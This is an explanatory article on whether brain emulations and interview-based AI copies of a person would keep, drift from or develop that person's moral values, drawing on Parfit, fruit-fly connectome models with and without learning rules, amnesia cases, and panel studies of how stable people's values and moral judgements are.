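# Value drift and moral development in brain emulations and AI copies of persons

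## What does it mean to copy a person, and to freeze the copy?

A copy of a person is software that thinks, or at least answers questions, as that person would. Philosophers and futurists have long discussed copies that are computer models of the person's brain, and researchers already make another kind from interviews and survey answers. Both kinds start from the person as they were at a particular time. The person may later change their mind, including on moral questions. The copy's values might stay the same, change in a different direction, or keep developing as the person's do.

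Suppose Anna has her brain scanned at 40, when she thinks the law should forbid doctors to help patients die. Over the next ten years she nurses her father through a long illness, reads and argues about the subject, and at 50 she thinks the law should allow it. What her copy thinks by then depends on what sort of copy it is, whether anyone has been running it, and whether it can learn from what has happened to it since the scan.

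### Two kinds of copy

A whole-brain emulation (also called an emulation, upload or em) is software that reproduces the working of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that person would. As the physicist Adrian Kent describes the proposal in *Replication Ethics* (2019), a scanner would identify every feature and process that matters to how someone's brain functions at a given moment, and a computer would then run them. Nobody has done this for a human, and it is probably a few decades off, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026).

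If the method worked, the copy would have Anna's values along with everything else in her mind. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) describes the hope as replicating all the psychological features of the original, though he doubts that a wiring diagram of the neurons would be enough. He notes that the method's advocates do not think they need a total understanding of the brain, only of its parts and how they interact. So the engineers could copy Anna's opinion of assisted dying without knowing what it was or where in her brain to find it.

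A record-based copy is an AI system that answers as a particular person would, using the person's interviews, writings, messages or survey answers, with no access to the brain. Researchers have built and tested such copies. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, since revised), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, asking about topics from their life story to their views on current issues. The transcripts averaged some 6,500 words. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money. To make each copy, the researchers put the person's transcript and survey answers in the prompt of a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the revised version) and told it to imitate that person. In Stanford HAI's *AI agents simulate 1052 individuals' personalities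 with impressive accuracy*, Park compares the result to a good friend or a therapist guessing how someone would answer.

The copies guessed survey answers well. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American attitudes survey, they picked the person's own answer 72.8% of the time. Park and colleagues withheld those answers from the model, and always choosing the most common answer would have scored 59.3%. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time, so the answers being predicted are somewhat noisy. The copies did worse on the games, where a copy with the full interview and surveys predicted what people did with their money no better than a copy that had only their demographic details. This matters for a study of values because it suggests that these copies capture what people say about right and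 wrong better than what they do when it costs them money.

The two kinds of copy differ in how they produce their answers, as well as in accuracy. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs by any means, and "emulation" for one that matches them by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and stated views very well. But a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and the model will probably fail in situations unlike those in the diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report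 that it had none. The same problem arises with a moral question that Anna never discussed with her interviewer. The record-based copy will give an opinion, quite possibly a plausible one, but the answer alone won't show whether Anna ever held it.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a paper on record-based copies, concedes that every such copy is "by design a lossy representation". The language model has to fill the gaps, using what it has learned from other people's writing. When Park and colleagues gave the same people's interviews and survey answers to a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, some of the copies' answers changed and the score fell from 72.8% to 69.0%. An operator who replaces the underlying model can therefore change what the copy "Anna" thinks without changing any record of what Anna said.

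### Four meanings of "frozen"

It is natural to call a copy frozen, and the word runs together four conditions in which Anna's copy would answer differently.

The copy may be a saved state, a stored description of a mind at one moment, which doesn't think or do anything until someone runs it. If someone starts it when Anna is 50, it will give the answer about assisted dying that she would have given at 40. It will remember her life only up to the scan, so it will have the date wrong by ten years unless somebody corrects it.

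A copy may also run without forming lasting memories. It can follow an argument, and perhaps concede it, but by the next day it has forgotten the argument. Park and colleagues' copies work roughly like this. The model receives the same material about the person with each query, and its replies are not added to that material. There are also intermediate cases. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models by how long their learning lasts, from none at all, through seconds and days, up to years. A copy whose learning lasted a few days might change its mind over a weekend and lose that change by the end of the month.

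An operator can also reset a running copy by stopping it and restarting it from an earlier saved state. Such a copy may still be able to learn. In March it might come round to Anna's later view, for reasons as good as hers, only for the operator to restore the earlier state on the first of April. If the operator resets it after every conversation, an onlooker could not tell it from a copy that has no lasting memory. The difference is that the operator chooses to reset it, and could instead look at what it learned and decide to keep it. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, lists "digital resets" among the things that could make a civilisation of emulations extremely stable.

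In the last condition, the copy is hardly frozen at all. It runs, remembers and learns, but receives no new information from its original. A review of brain modelling led by researchers at Warwick calls for models that keep pace with a living brain, and the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* says a useful model should not be "frozen at the moment it is built". New measurements from the person would unfreeze the copy in this sense, but it could learn something every day without them. Karnofsky expects emulations to think just as their originals do at first, then to diverge as they have different experiences and develop different ways of thinking. Anna's copy has not nursed anyone. It may keep her old view, reach her new one by another route, or arrive at a view that neither of them would have predicted at 40. If it runs faster than a brain, it may also have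 had much more than ten years to do so.

Suppose Anna wants the copy to agree with her again. If it is a saved state, she needs a new scan. If it cannot form memories, she can give it a note of her present views every time it runs. If someone keeps resetting it, she can ask them to stop or to reset it to a later state. If it learns on its own, there may be no remedy. She can tell it that she has changed her mind (Karnofsky imagines originals and emulations exchanging emails), but the copy learns only that someone else now believes something different, and it can read her reasons and disagree.

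### Drift and development

Here, a person's values are what they think matters and how much it matters, including the moral views that guide their actions. Value drift is a change in an agent's values that the agent, before the change, would not have accepted as an improvement. Moral development is a change in moral outlook that comes from learning, experience or argument, and that one can defend as an improvement.

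The size of a change in values is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether the change is drift or development. One could measure it by giving Anna the same questionnaire at 40 and at 50 and counting the answers that changed. Now imagine two emulations of Anna at 40. One spends ten years much as she did, caring for someone who is dying and arguing with people who disagree, and comes to favour assisted dying. An engineer adjusts some settings in the other, and it favours assisted dying the same day. The two could give identical answers to the questionnaire, but only the first emulation's change might count as development. Small changes can also be drift. A copy that shifts its opinions a little each year towards what its owner likes to hear is drifting, even if no single year's change is large enough to notice.

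The cause of a change is a better guide. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) uses it for a related purpose, to say when a person's character has continued through a change. On one of the views he sets out, continuity survives even a radical change of character if the change has a normal cause, such as the person's deliberate effort, growing older, or a natural response to certain experiences. Continuity fails when abnormal interference, such as direct tampering with the brain, produces a radical change that the person did not want. This test classifies the two emulations correctly, but it doesn't establish that a change is development, since a change can have a normal cause and still be for the worse, as when someone becomes callous with age.

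An earlier essay, *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973), shows how hard the remaining cases are. Parfit imagines a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit large estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically. It can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he later asks for it. In middle age he does ask. Parfit distinguishes this from the case of a smoker who asks a friend never to give him a cigarette, even if he begs. Addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, so the friend can discount the begging. The husband, however, is in his right senses and has changed his mind through ordinary causes. To the young man this is the drift he feared, while the older man might call it learning how the world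 works. His wife may feel that she owes her promise to the young man, and that he is no longer there to release her from it.

With a copy, the young man would still be there. Someone could start the saved state and ask him, and he would presumably say what he said before. It is less clear that his answer should settle anything, because the definitions of value drift and moral development overlap. A man who grew up thinking slavery natural might at 20 have rejected with disgust the case against slavery that he defends at 60. That change fits the definition of value drift, but it is also a clear case of moral development. Much depends on what the earlier self may learn before giving a verdict. If Anna at 40 is told only where she will end up, she may well recoil. If she first lived through her father's illness, she would probably accept it, but by then she would be Anna at 50. Any test for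 telling drift from learning has to let the earlier self learn more than the bare outcome but less than everything that led to it.

### Whether the copy is Anna

Much of the philosophical writing on copies asks whether the copy would be the same person as the original. We can study a copy's values without settling that question, but some of the vocabulary is useful. In Parfit's terms, a direct psychological connection holds when someone remembers an earlier experience, carries out an earlier intention, or still has an earlier belief or desire. Psychological connectedness consists of these connections and comes in degrees. It is strong when, over any day, at least half as many connections hold as over a day in the life of nearly any actual person. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Anna at 50 may have few direct connections with Anna at 10 and still be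 continuous with her, because she was strongly connected from each day to the next. Relation R is connectedness, continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause. Parfit argues that this relation is what matters in survival, that any cause will do, and that the relation can matter even when the later person is not the same person as the earlier one.

Identity seems to fail when the chain branches. In one of Parfit's stories, a scanner records a man's body and brain without destroying them, and a machine on Mars builds a replica. The man on Earth then learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. The replica promises to look after the man's family and finish his book, which he can do because he has all the man's drafts and intentions. Parfit concludes that dying with such a replica in place is about as good as ordinary survival. But the man and his replica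 coexist for only a few days, which is too little time for a serious disagreement, while Anna and her copy may coexist for forty years. On the day of the scan, the copy has all of Anna's beliefs and intentions. Ten years later, if both have been living and learning, each is continuous with Anna at 40, but neither remembers the other's decade. In terms of direct connections, a saved state from the day of the scan is then closer to Anna at 40 than Anna herself is.

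Someone who thinks that the copy is a stranger with Anna's memories can agree with all of this. Mandelbaum similarly notes that emulation could succeed for other purposes even if it did not preserve personal identity. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, note that we already separate identity from psychological similarity in ordinary life, since a man of eighty may share nothing psychologically with the child he was, and nobody says that the child died. What the copy would say about assisted dying, and whether ten years of argument would change its view, depend on how the copy works, whether or not it is Anna.

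The same goes for consciousness, at least at this stage. Karnofsky thinks a sufficiently detailed emulation would be conscious, but he also considers the case where he is wrong. Emulations would still believe themselves conscious, because their originals do, and could still set up communities to preserve the values they care about. Kent takes the doubts about both consciousness and identity seriously but assumes them away to ask what repeated copies of one life would be worth. Questions about values don't require even that assumption. A record-based copy that nobody takes to be conscious can still misreport what Anna now thinks, and people may act on the report. Consciousness does affect what one may do to the copy, because resetting a conscious copy takes away what someone has learned.

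## Would a running brain emulation go on learning?

An emulation of Anna would go on learning only if its builders reproduced the brain's learning processes in software. A scan alone doesn't supply those processes, because brains learn largely by changing the connections between their cells, and a scan records those connections at a single moment. The builders can keep the scanned connections fixed, as most whole-brain models of the fruit fly do, or add rules for changing them, as a few researchers did with fly brain models in 2026. These fly models are the closest thing there is to a test of whether a copied brain stays the same.

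### What a scan contains

In the usual proposal, technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each cell through the stack. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons (nerve cells) connect to each other and how many synapses, or signalling junctions, link them. Modellers often use the number of synapses between two neurons as a rough measure of the connection's strength. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical plan from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) thought it unclear how much a synapse's shape reveals about its strength.

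According to Zanichelli and colleagues, electron microscopy reveals little about which signalling chemicals a synapse uses, which receptors detect them, or which ion channels make a neuron easy or hard to excite. It also doesn't show the action of neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole groups of neurons respond and learn. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators and expected that an emulation would have to model all their interactions, because neuromodulators affect mood, learning and perception. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues found that brain models still mostly omit them.

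The scan also lacks the learning rule, which determines how much a connection strengthens or weakens, depending on what the neurons on either side are doing and which chemicals are present. No still picture contains this rule, just as a photograph of a chess position doesn't show how the pieces move. Sandberg and Bostrom state that an emulation needs both a database of low-level facts about one brain and knowledge of the local rules by which brain states change. The scan supplies the facts, but the rules have to come from experiments on living tissue, so Anna's copy would probably learn by rules that scientists had worked out on other brains.

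Randal Koene, who took part in the workshop behind the 2008 plan, thinks it hardly touched this half of the problem. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he said the plan dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data and did not explain how to work out what an unknown component does. He considers working that out fundamental to deciding how much detail an emulation needs.

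Some of the missing rules concern slow changes. A synapse can weaken or strengthen briefly after heavy use, while longer-lasting changes take minutes to hours. The small spines on which many synapses sit can appear or disappear within days, and neurons grow and retract the branches that receive their signals over months. A few regions of the adult brain also produce new neurons, over a week or more. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation could probably do without new neurons if it only had to run faithfully for a few days, without long-term memory or adaptation, but that the remodelling of branches and spines was likely to matter for learning even in an adult. So an emulation without these slow changes might behave just like Anna for a week but be unable to change as she did over ten years.

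A scan may also miss anything the brain held only as electrical activity, such as a telephone number someone is about to dial. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the copy to have amnesia for the time just before the scan. They did not expect this gap to erase the person, since people recover from comas and from near-drownings in icy water that stopped their brain activity for a while.

### Running the brain with its connections fixed

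The best-known model of a whole fly brain, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, has about 139,000 neurons and takes its connections from an adult fly's connectome. To simulate the taste of sugar, the software makes the sugar-sensing neurons fire. Each firing raises the voltage of the neurons downstream, or lowers it if the sending neuron is inhibitory, by an amount that depends on the number of synapses between them. A neuron whose voltage passes a threshold fires and resets. Otherwise its voltage leaks back towards its resting level within a few hundredths of a second. When the activity reaches a certain motor neuron, the fly puts out its proboscis to feed.

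Throughout all this, the voltages change constantly, but the connections stay fixed. Once the sugar is gone and the activity has died down, the model returns to its earlier state. Leaving aside random noise, the thousandth taste of sugar has the same effect as the first, even if a shock followed every earlier taste.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body. In a widely shared video, the virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim, but Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), lists plasticity (the capacity of connections to change), learning, internal state and hormonal changes as "largely missing". A real fly treats the same taste differently when it is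 hungry, full or ready to lay eggs. The virtual fly's legs are moved by software that engineers had already trained to imitate real flies, and a handful of neurons in the brain model only steer the walk.

Other demonstrations need the same care. After a map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord came out in September 2026, people posted videos of fly brains playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked at how they worked and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. He reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that the maker of one video said the system was overtrained on a single music track and failed on others.

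A brain with fixed connections can still have short-term memory, because activity may circulate in it for a while. Choe, Kwon and Chung (2012), in *Time, Consciousness, and Mind Uploading*, showed this with small artificial networks that had to catch two falling balls, one of which went out of sight while the network moved toward the other. The networks' connections stayed fixed during the task. Networks in which signals ran only forwards, from sensors to movement, caught about half the balls. Networks with loops caught more than 90%, because the loops kept a trace of the ball that had disappeared. Forward-only networks did equally well once they could drop markers on the ground and detect them later.

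Anna's emulation, with its connections fixed, might hold on to an argument in the same way, and it might leave itself notes. But lasting activity isn't necessarily a memory of anything in particular. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of a fly's brain and nerve cord in which a smell could switch on activity that continued after the smell had gone. The activity was nearly the same for both smells tested.

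### People who form no lasting memories

The nearest evidence about a human mind in something like this condition comes from severe amnesia. *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) describes a man known as KC, whose brain was badly damaged in a motorcycle accident in 1981. The damage included the hippocampus, a region needed for forming new memories of events. KC could not recall any experience from before or after the accident, though he still knew facts about his life, such as that he had finished high school. He also could not imagine future experiences. When a psychologist asked what he would be doing the next day, he said his mind was blank.

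Craver and colleagues found that KC still cared about later consequences, although many researchers had taken answers like his to mean that such patients live in a permanent present. In choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one up to ten years later, he discounted the future about as much as healthy people of his age. Three other amnesic patients also chose much as healthy people did. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, KC scored in the lowest percentile for living for present pleasure. He could explain what regret is, but he couldn't name anything that he or anyone close to him regretted.

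KC's case suggests that a mind can keep its values, and weigh the future by them, without forming memories of what happens to it. An emulation with fixed connections would therefore not necessarily act on impulse. It is less clear whether KC himself stopped changing. He was something of a daredevil before his accident and calm and quiet afterwards. The injury may have caused that change, but when asked to describe himself he described the calm man, which he can only have learned since the accident. He also underestimated his age by about ten years. If he had still believed he was about 30, his age at the accident, he would have been wrong by more than twenty years by 2005. He may have estimated his age from his reflection, but either way he was taking in some information about the present.

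Other patients have much stranger experiences. *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) describes three people with inflammation of the hippocampus who kept feeling that they had just woken up. One said it was as if she had not lived for a while. They resemble Clive Wearing, an English musician who wrote repeatedly in his diary that he was now awake. All three patients in the paper could talk and describe what was in front of them, so they seem to have had trouble joining one moment to the next. An emulation that formed no memories might be like KC or like these patients, and we can't tell from these cases which it would be.

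Moral judgement also survives, but perhaps not unchanged. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016) reports how patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain responded to dilemmas in which harming one person would bring about a greater good. The patients rejected harmful actions of any kind, and they were more emotionally aroused than usual while deciding. Patients with damage to a connected region at the front of the brain tend instead to accept the harm for the sake of the result. Studies of moral judgement in amnesia don't all agree, so we can't confidently predict that Anna's copy would become stricter. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that stopping new memories preserves a person's moral outlook exactly.

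An emulation with fixed connections would be less impaired than these patients in some ways and more impaired in others. It would keep a whole hippocampus and all of Anna's old memories, whereas the patients lost tissue and, with it, some capacity to imagine scenes. But people with amnesia can often still acquire habits and skills, and the emulation could not if every connection were fixed.

### Adding a learning rule

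In November 2026 Daniel Asis, an independent researcher, published *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, which gave the whole-brain fly model a way to learn. Asis let only one kind of connection change, in the mushroom body, where flies store memories of smells. Each smell activates a small set of neurons there called Kenyon cells, which pass signals to output neurons. Some output neurons make the fly approach the smell, and others make the fly avoid it. In a living fly, punishment releases dopamine, which weakens the synapses from whichever Kenyon cells are active at the time, and the smell loses its attraction.

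Asis wrote this into the model as a short formula. In each training trial, every changeable connection onto an approach neuron weakens by

η × e × d × w₀

where e is the firing rate of the Kenyon cell, d is the firing rate of the dopamine neurons, w₀ is the connection's original strength and η is a constant, set at 5 × 10⁻⁶. If a Kenyon cell fires 20 times a second while the dopamine neurons fire 100 times a second, its connection loses 1% of its original strength. If the cell is silent, the connection loses nothing. The formula therefore ties the lesson to the smell that was present. After each trial, every weakened connection also recovers 1% of what it has lost.

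The model has no sense of pain, so Asis punished it by making the dopamine neurons fire. After 30 trials, the approach neurons' response to the punished smell had fallen from 11.3 firings a second to 0.3, while their response to other smells had changed little. With the rule switched off, the same 30 trials had almost no effect. The trained brain could then learn to avoid a second smell 85.5% as strongly as an untrained brain did, while keeping 88% of what it had learned about the first. A second version of the rule, in which dopamine that arrives before the smell strengthens the connection, let a simulated fly unlearn and relearn the lesson four times in a row, whereas with the first version the fly got stuck after one cycle.

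The same scanned brain learns only if a learning rule is running. But the author's modeling choices partly determine how this simulated fly learns. The changed connections kept 74% of their weakening over a pause of 30 trials, but Asis points out that this follows from the model's recovery rate of 1% a trial (0.99³⁰ is 0.74), so it isn't evidence about real flies. Whether learning the second smell eroded the memory of the first depended on whether the model included connections made of fewer than five synapses. The model also could not learn from reward, because in this version the taste of sugar failed to activate the dopamine neurons that signal reward. A copy of a person that learned from pain but not from pleasure would certainly change over ten years, but not in the way the person would have.

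An emulation with the correct learning rule can still learn the wrong thing if the rest of the brain is slightly wrong. Minnick and colleagues also used dopamine to weaken the mushroom body's output connections, and their simulated fly turned away from a smell it had previously approached. At first, though, training on one smell reduced the response to another just as much, as if the fly had learned to dislike smells in general. This happened because a smell activated 68% of the Kenyon cells in the model, which used the connectome and standard settings unchanged, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly. Learning became specific to the trained smell only after Minnick and colleagues cut the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength.

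Adjusting a model until it learns properly may give it the wrong settings. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) tries 200 combinations of settings that the connectome doesn't fix, in a model of the same part of the fly brain. The model learned well with 95 of them, but imaging of real flies pointed to settings where it mostly learned badly. Either the model lacks something that real flies have or the imaging is misleading, and the paper doesn't settle which. An engineer who tuned the model until it learned would have chosen settings that conflict with the imaging evidence. Tuning a human emulation the same way could produce a copy that takes in new arguments well but is more easily persuaded than Anna was.

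### Standing still as a defect or a choice

Sandberg and Bostrom include the ability to learn in their criteria for a successful emulation, which they arrange in levels. A functional brain emulation produces basic brain activity of the right kind, such as a waking or sleeping state. A species-generic emulation has the full range of human behaviour and the full human capacity to learn. Above that is the individual emulation, whose activity is more like that of one particular brain than any other, and which keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. Higher still is a copy that could pass for the person among people who know them. A copy that talked like a particular person and had their memories and opinions, but could never learn, would not meet even the species-generic criterion.

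They treat the model's level of detail separately from the criteria, and list eleven levels, from large functional modules down to quantum physics. The fly models are roughly at the fourth level, networks of neurons that fire. Most of the workshop's participants expected a human emulation to need somewhere between the fourth level and the sixth, which adds the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. One participant, John Fiala, thought the fourth might be enough to capture what is specific to an individual brain, but suspected that modelling how cells adapt through their proteins and internal signals would require the sixth or a still finer level. If he is right, a coarse emulation might be recognisably Anna but learn poorly.

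Nobody is close to testing this with a human brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. They also note that the longest recordings of brain activity in any animal cover less than a hundredth of its lifespan. A change in values like Anna's takes years, and researchers have no continuous record of a brain going through one.

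An emulation that could learn might also stay unchanged because someone wanted it to. Asis turned learning off in the control runs and kept the connections fixed while testing the trained fly in its simulated body. The owner of a human emulation might do the same to get consistent answers. Resetting the emulation would have a similar effect. Companies usually keep a language model's connections fixed while people use it. In either case, the copy's views would stay the same because its builders had failed to reproduce some part of learning or had decided to switch it off, not because copying a brain by itself keeps its values from changing.

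Sandberg and Bostrom suggest checking part of this in animals by training a snail or an insect, scanning it, and seeing whether the emulation still responds as trained. That would test whether memories survive the scan. Testing learning would also require teaching the emulation something new and comparing its progress with that of living animals. This might take an afternoon for a lesson about smells, but it would take years of subjective time for the kind of change Anna went through, and the copy would need experiences at least as demanding as hers.

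## How far do living people's values move after the moment of copying?

A snapshot of a person's values goes out of date only as fast as they change. Researchers have measured that speed by asking the same people the same questions repeatedly, in some cases for more than twenty years. The answers change, but much of the change is back and forth, which doesn't make a snapshot more out of date.

Most research on values uses a scheme devised by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare and for nature) form a group called self-transcendence. The opposite group, self-enhancement, consists of achievement and power. Conservation covers tradition, conformity and security, and its opposite, openness to change, covers self-direction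 and stimulation. Hedonism sits between openness to change and self-enhancement. People rate how important each value is to them, and researchers usually subtract each person's average rating so that the scores reflect the person's priorities rather than a tendency to rate everything highly.

Anna's scores could move away from her snapshot in two ways. She might change as people her age typically do, for instance by caring a little more about security every year. If everyone changed at the same rate, her rank would stay the same, and the owner of an old snapshot could correct it by adding the usual amount. Or she might move up or down relative to other people. A table of average changes couldn't correct for that, so someone would have to ask her.

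### Average change with age

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. On average, security and universalism became more important to them and stimulation less important, while the importance of achievement, conformity and hedonism did not change. The youngest group, who were about 21 when the study began, changed most. Each older generation changed less, and the oldest hardly changed.

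In Germany the change continued into people's forties. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analysed 18 years of answers from 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers, who were 28 on average at the start and 46 at the end. The largest average shift was in conservation, which rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a 0 to 8 scale. Openness to change dipped in their thirties and then recovered. In a much larger sample of the general population, followed for up to 26 years, self-transcendence and conservation also rose with age and self-enhancement fell.

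These averages move slowly. In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) studied 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 from the Dutch panel. Universalism, one of the fastest-moving values, rose by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, or a fifth of a standard deviation over ten years (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people's scores are spread). About half of the variation in scores was between people, and the other half was between the same person's answers on different occasions. But people's individual trends over time explained only 1 to 2% of the variation. Correcting Anna's snapshot for the usual effects of ageing would therefore achieve very little.

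### Changes in people's order

Researchers measure whether people keep their places relative to one another by correlating earlier scores with later ones. The correlation is 1 if everyone keeps their place and 0 if the earlier order doesn't predict the later one. In Leijen and colleagues' sample, it averaged 0.53 between consecutive surveys, one to three years apart, and 0.44 over all twelve years. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues found higher correlations among 270 people who were in their twenties at the start: 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four.

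We can turn a correlation into something easier to picture. Take two people at random, and suppose that scores on some value are normally distributed and that scores at the two dates correlate at r. The gap between the two people's scores is then normally distributed at each date, and the earlier and later gaps also correlate at r. The two people have kept their order if both gaps have the same sign, and the probability of that is

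1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This gives a probability of 1/2 when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. With r = 0.6, arcsin(r) is 0.6435, and dividing by π gives 0.205, so the probability is about 0.70. With the Dutch twelve-year figure of 0.44, if Anna cared more about security than her neighbour did on the day of the scan, the chance that she still does twelve years later is about 65%. Leijen and colleagues correlated ranks instead of raw scores, but adjusting for this still gives about 65%.

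Most of this shuffling shows up within six weeks, so it is weak evidence that a snapshot goes out of date quickly. By the same calculation, about 23 of every 100 pairs of people would swap places within six weeks, 31 within one to three years and 35 within twelve years. The six-week figure uses the average correlation of 0.75 that Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite for repeated tests. It comes from other samples and questionnaires, so the comparison is rough. People's deepest priorities can't have changed that much in six weeks, so much of the shuffling probably comes from mood, hasty answers and short questionnaires (the Dutch survey measured stimulation with a single item, "an exciting life").

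Some people's values do change a great deal. Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, but for a quarter of the sample it was below 0.47. In every generation, at least one person's ranking nearly reversed, although careless answers could also explain this.

Major events might explain some of the larger changes. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combines 35 studies that measured values before and after an event or over a period of time. The average change was about a third of a standard deviation, but results varied so much between studies that Pop and David don't treat this as a general effect. War and terrorism were associated with a change of 0.94 standard deviations in conservation values, based on only three samples, and regional economic upheavals with one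 of 0.79, based on only two. Education was associated with changes of 0.2 to 0.3. The passage of time alone was associated with changes at least as large, so a before-and-after comparison doesn't show that the event caused the change. The events they list don't include anything much like nursing a dying parent.

### Moral judgements from one week to the next

Schwartz's values are broad, so Anna could keep all of hers while changing her mind about assisted dying. Judgements about particular cases can change within days.

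Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could save five lives by causing one death. The participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it. Six to eight days later they judged the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.66. About half of the answers changed, by two points on average, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the other way. More than half of the participants reversed at least one of their six judgements.

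Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the same people a third time, to find out whether they had changed their minds for good reasons, perhaps after thinking about the dilemmas during the week. Of these people, 241 gave usable answers. Changes that came from reasoning ought to last, but people who had changed an answer once were more likely to change it again. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to change their answers. Participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about a dilemma accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Most of these changes look like neither moral development nor value drift, because people had apparently learned nothing that changed their minds and their new answers tended not to last.

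*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that people's agreement with general moral statements was about as unstable as their judgements of dilemmas, even though the dilemmas are artificial and set one moral concern against another. Retests of one widely used questionnaire of such statements gave correlations between 0.68 and 0.82 in one study and between 0.46 and 0.75 in another.

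This affects the two kinds of copy differently. A record-based copy made from one interview contains whatever Anna happened to say that afternoon. An emulation would contain whatever in her produces the answers, and would presumably waver as she does. Either copy could disagree with her a week later even if her outlook had not changed, which is why tests of record-based copies often compare the copy's scores with people's own retest scores.

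### Lasting change or return to a baseline

Two surveys can't distinguish a lasting change from a passing one, because in both cases the second answer differs from the first. Three surveys can. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used three to compare two accounts of how adults answer the same question over the years. In the active updating model, a person starts from their previous answer and adds the effect of whatever has happened since:

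answer now = previous answer + new influences

Each influence then carries forward into all later answers. In the settled dispositions model, the person has a baseline that formed before the study began, and influences push each answer away from it only for a while:

answer now = baseline + temporary influences

The models disagree about how best to predict a person's third answer. If people update, the second answer already includes everything that matters, and the first adds nothing. If they return to a baseline, the first and second answers are equally good clues to where it is. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

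predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

where α is a constant, β measures how predictable the answers are overall, and φ is the share of the weight that goes to the second answer. If everyone has a settled baseline, φ is 0.5. The more lasting change there is, the closer φ comes to 1.

They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, the American survey that Park and colleagues used to test their copies. The survey interviewed people three times over four years, in panels that ran between 2006 and 2014. For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 questions showed no evidence of updating.

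One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about half, or 129 people, would have given the new answer again at the third interview. Instead, 147 did, an excess of 18 people, or less than 1% of the sample. This question showed more lasting change than average, and the figure did not exceed 5% on any question.

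A second method gave a stronger result. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, fitted both models to all three rounds of answers at once, separately for each question in each panel. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% of the 536 cases and the updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which asked about reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun in the home, none of which is a moral opinion.

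For most attitudes, an answer from four years ago predicts what someone thinks today about as well as an answer from two years ago. The main weakness of a single interview about these attitudes is that it records the person's answers on one particular day, so several interviews spread over a few years would probably make a better record than one recent interview.

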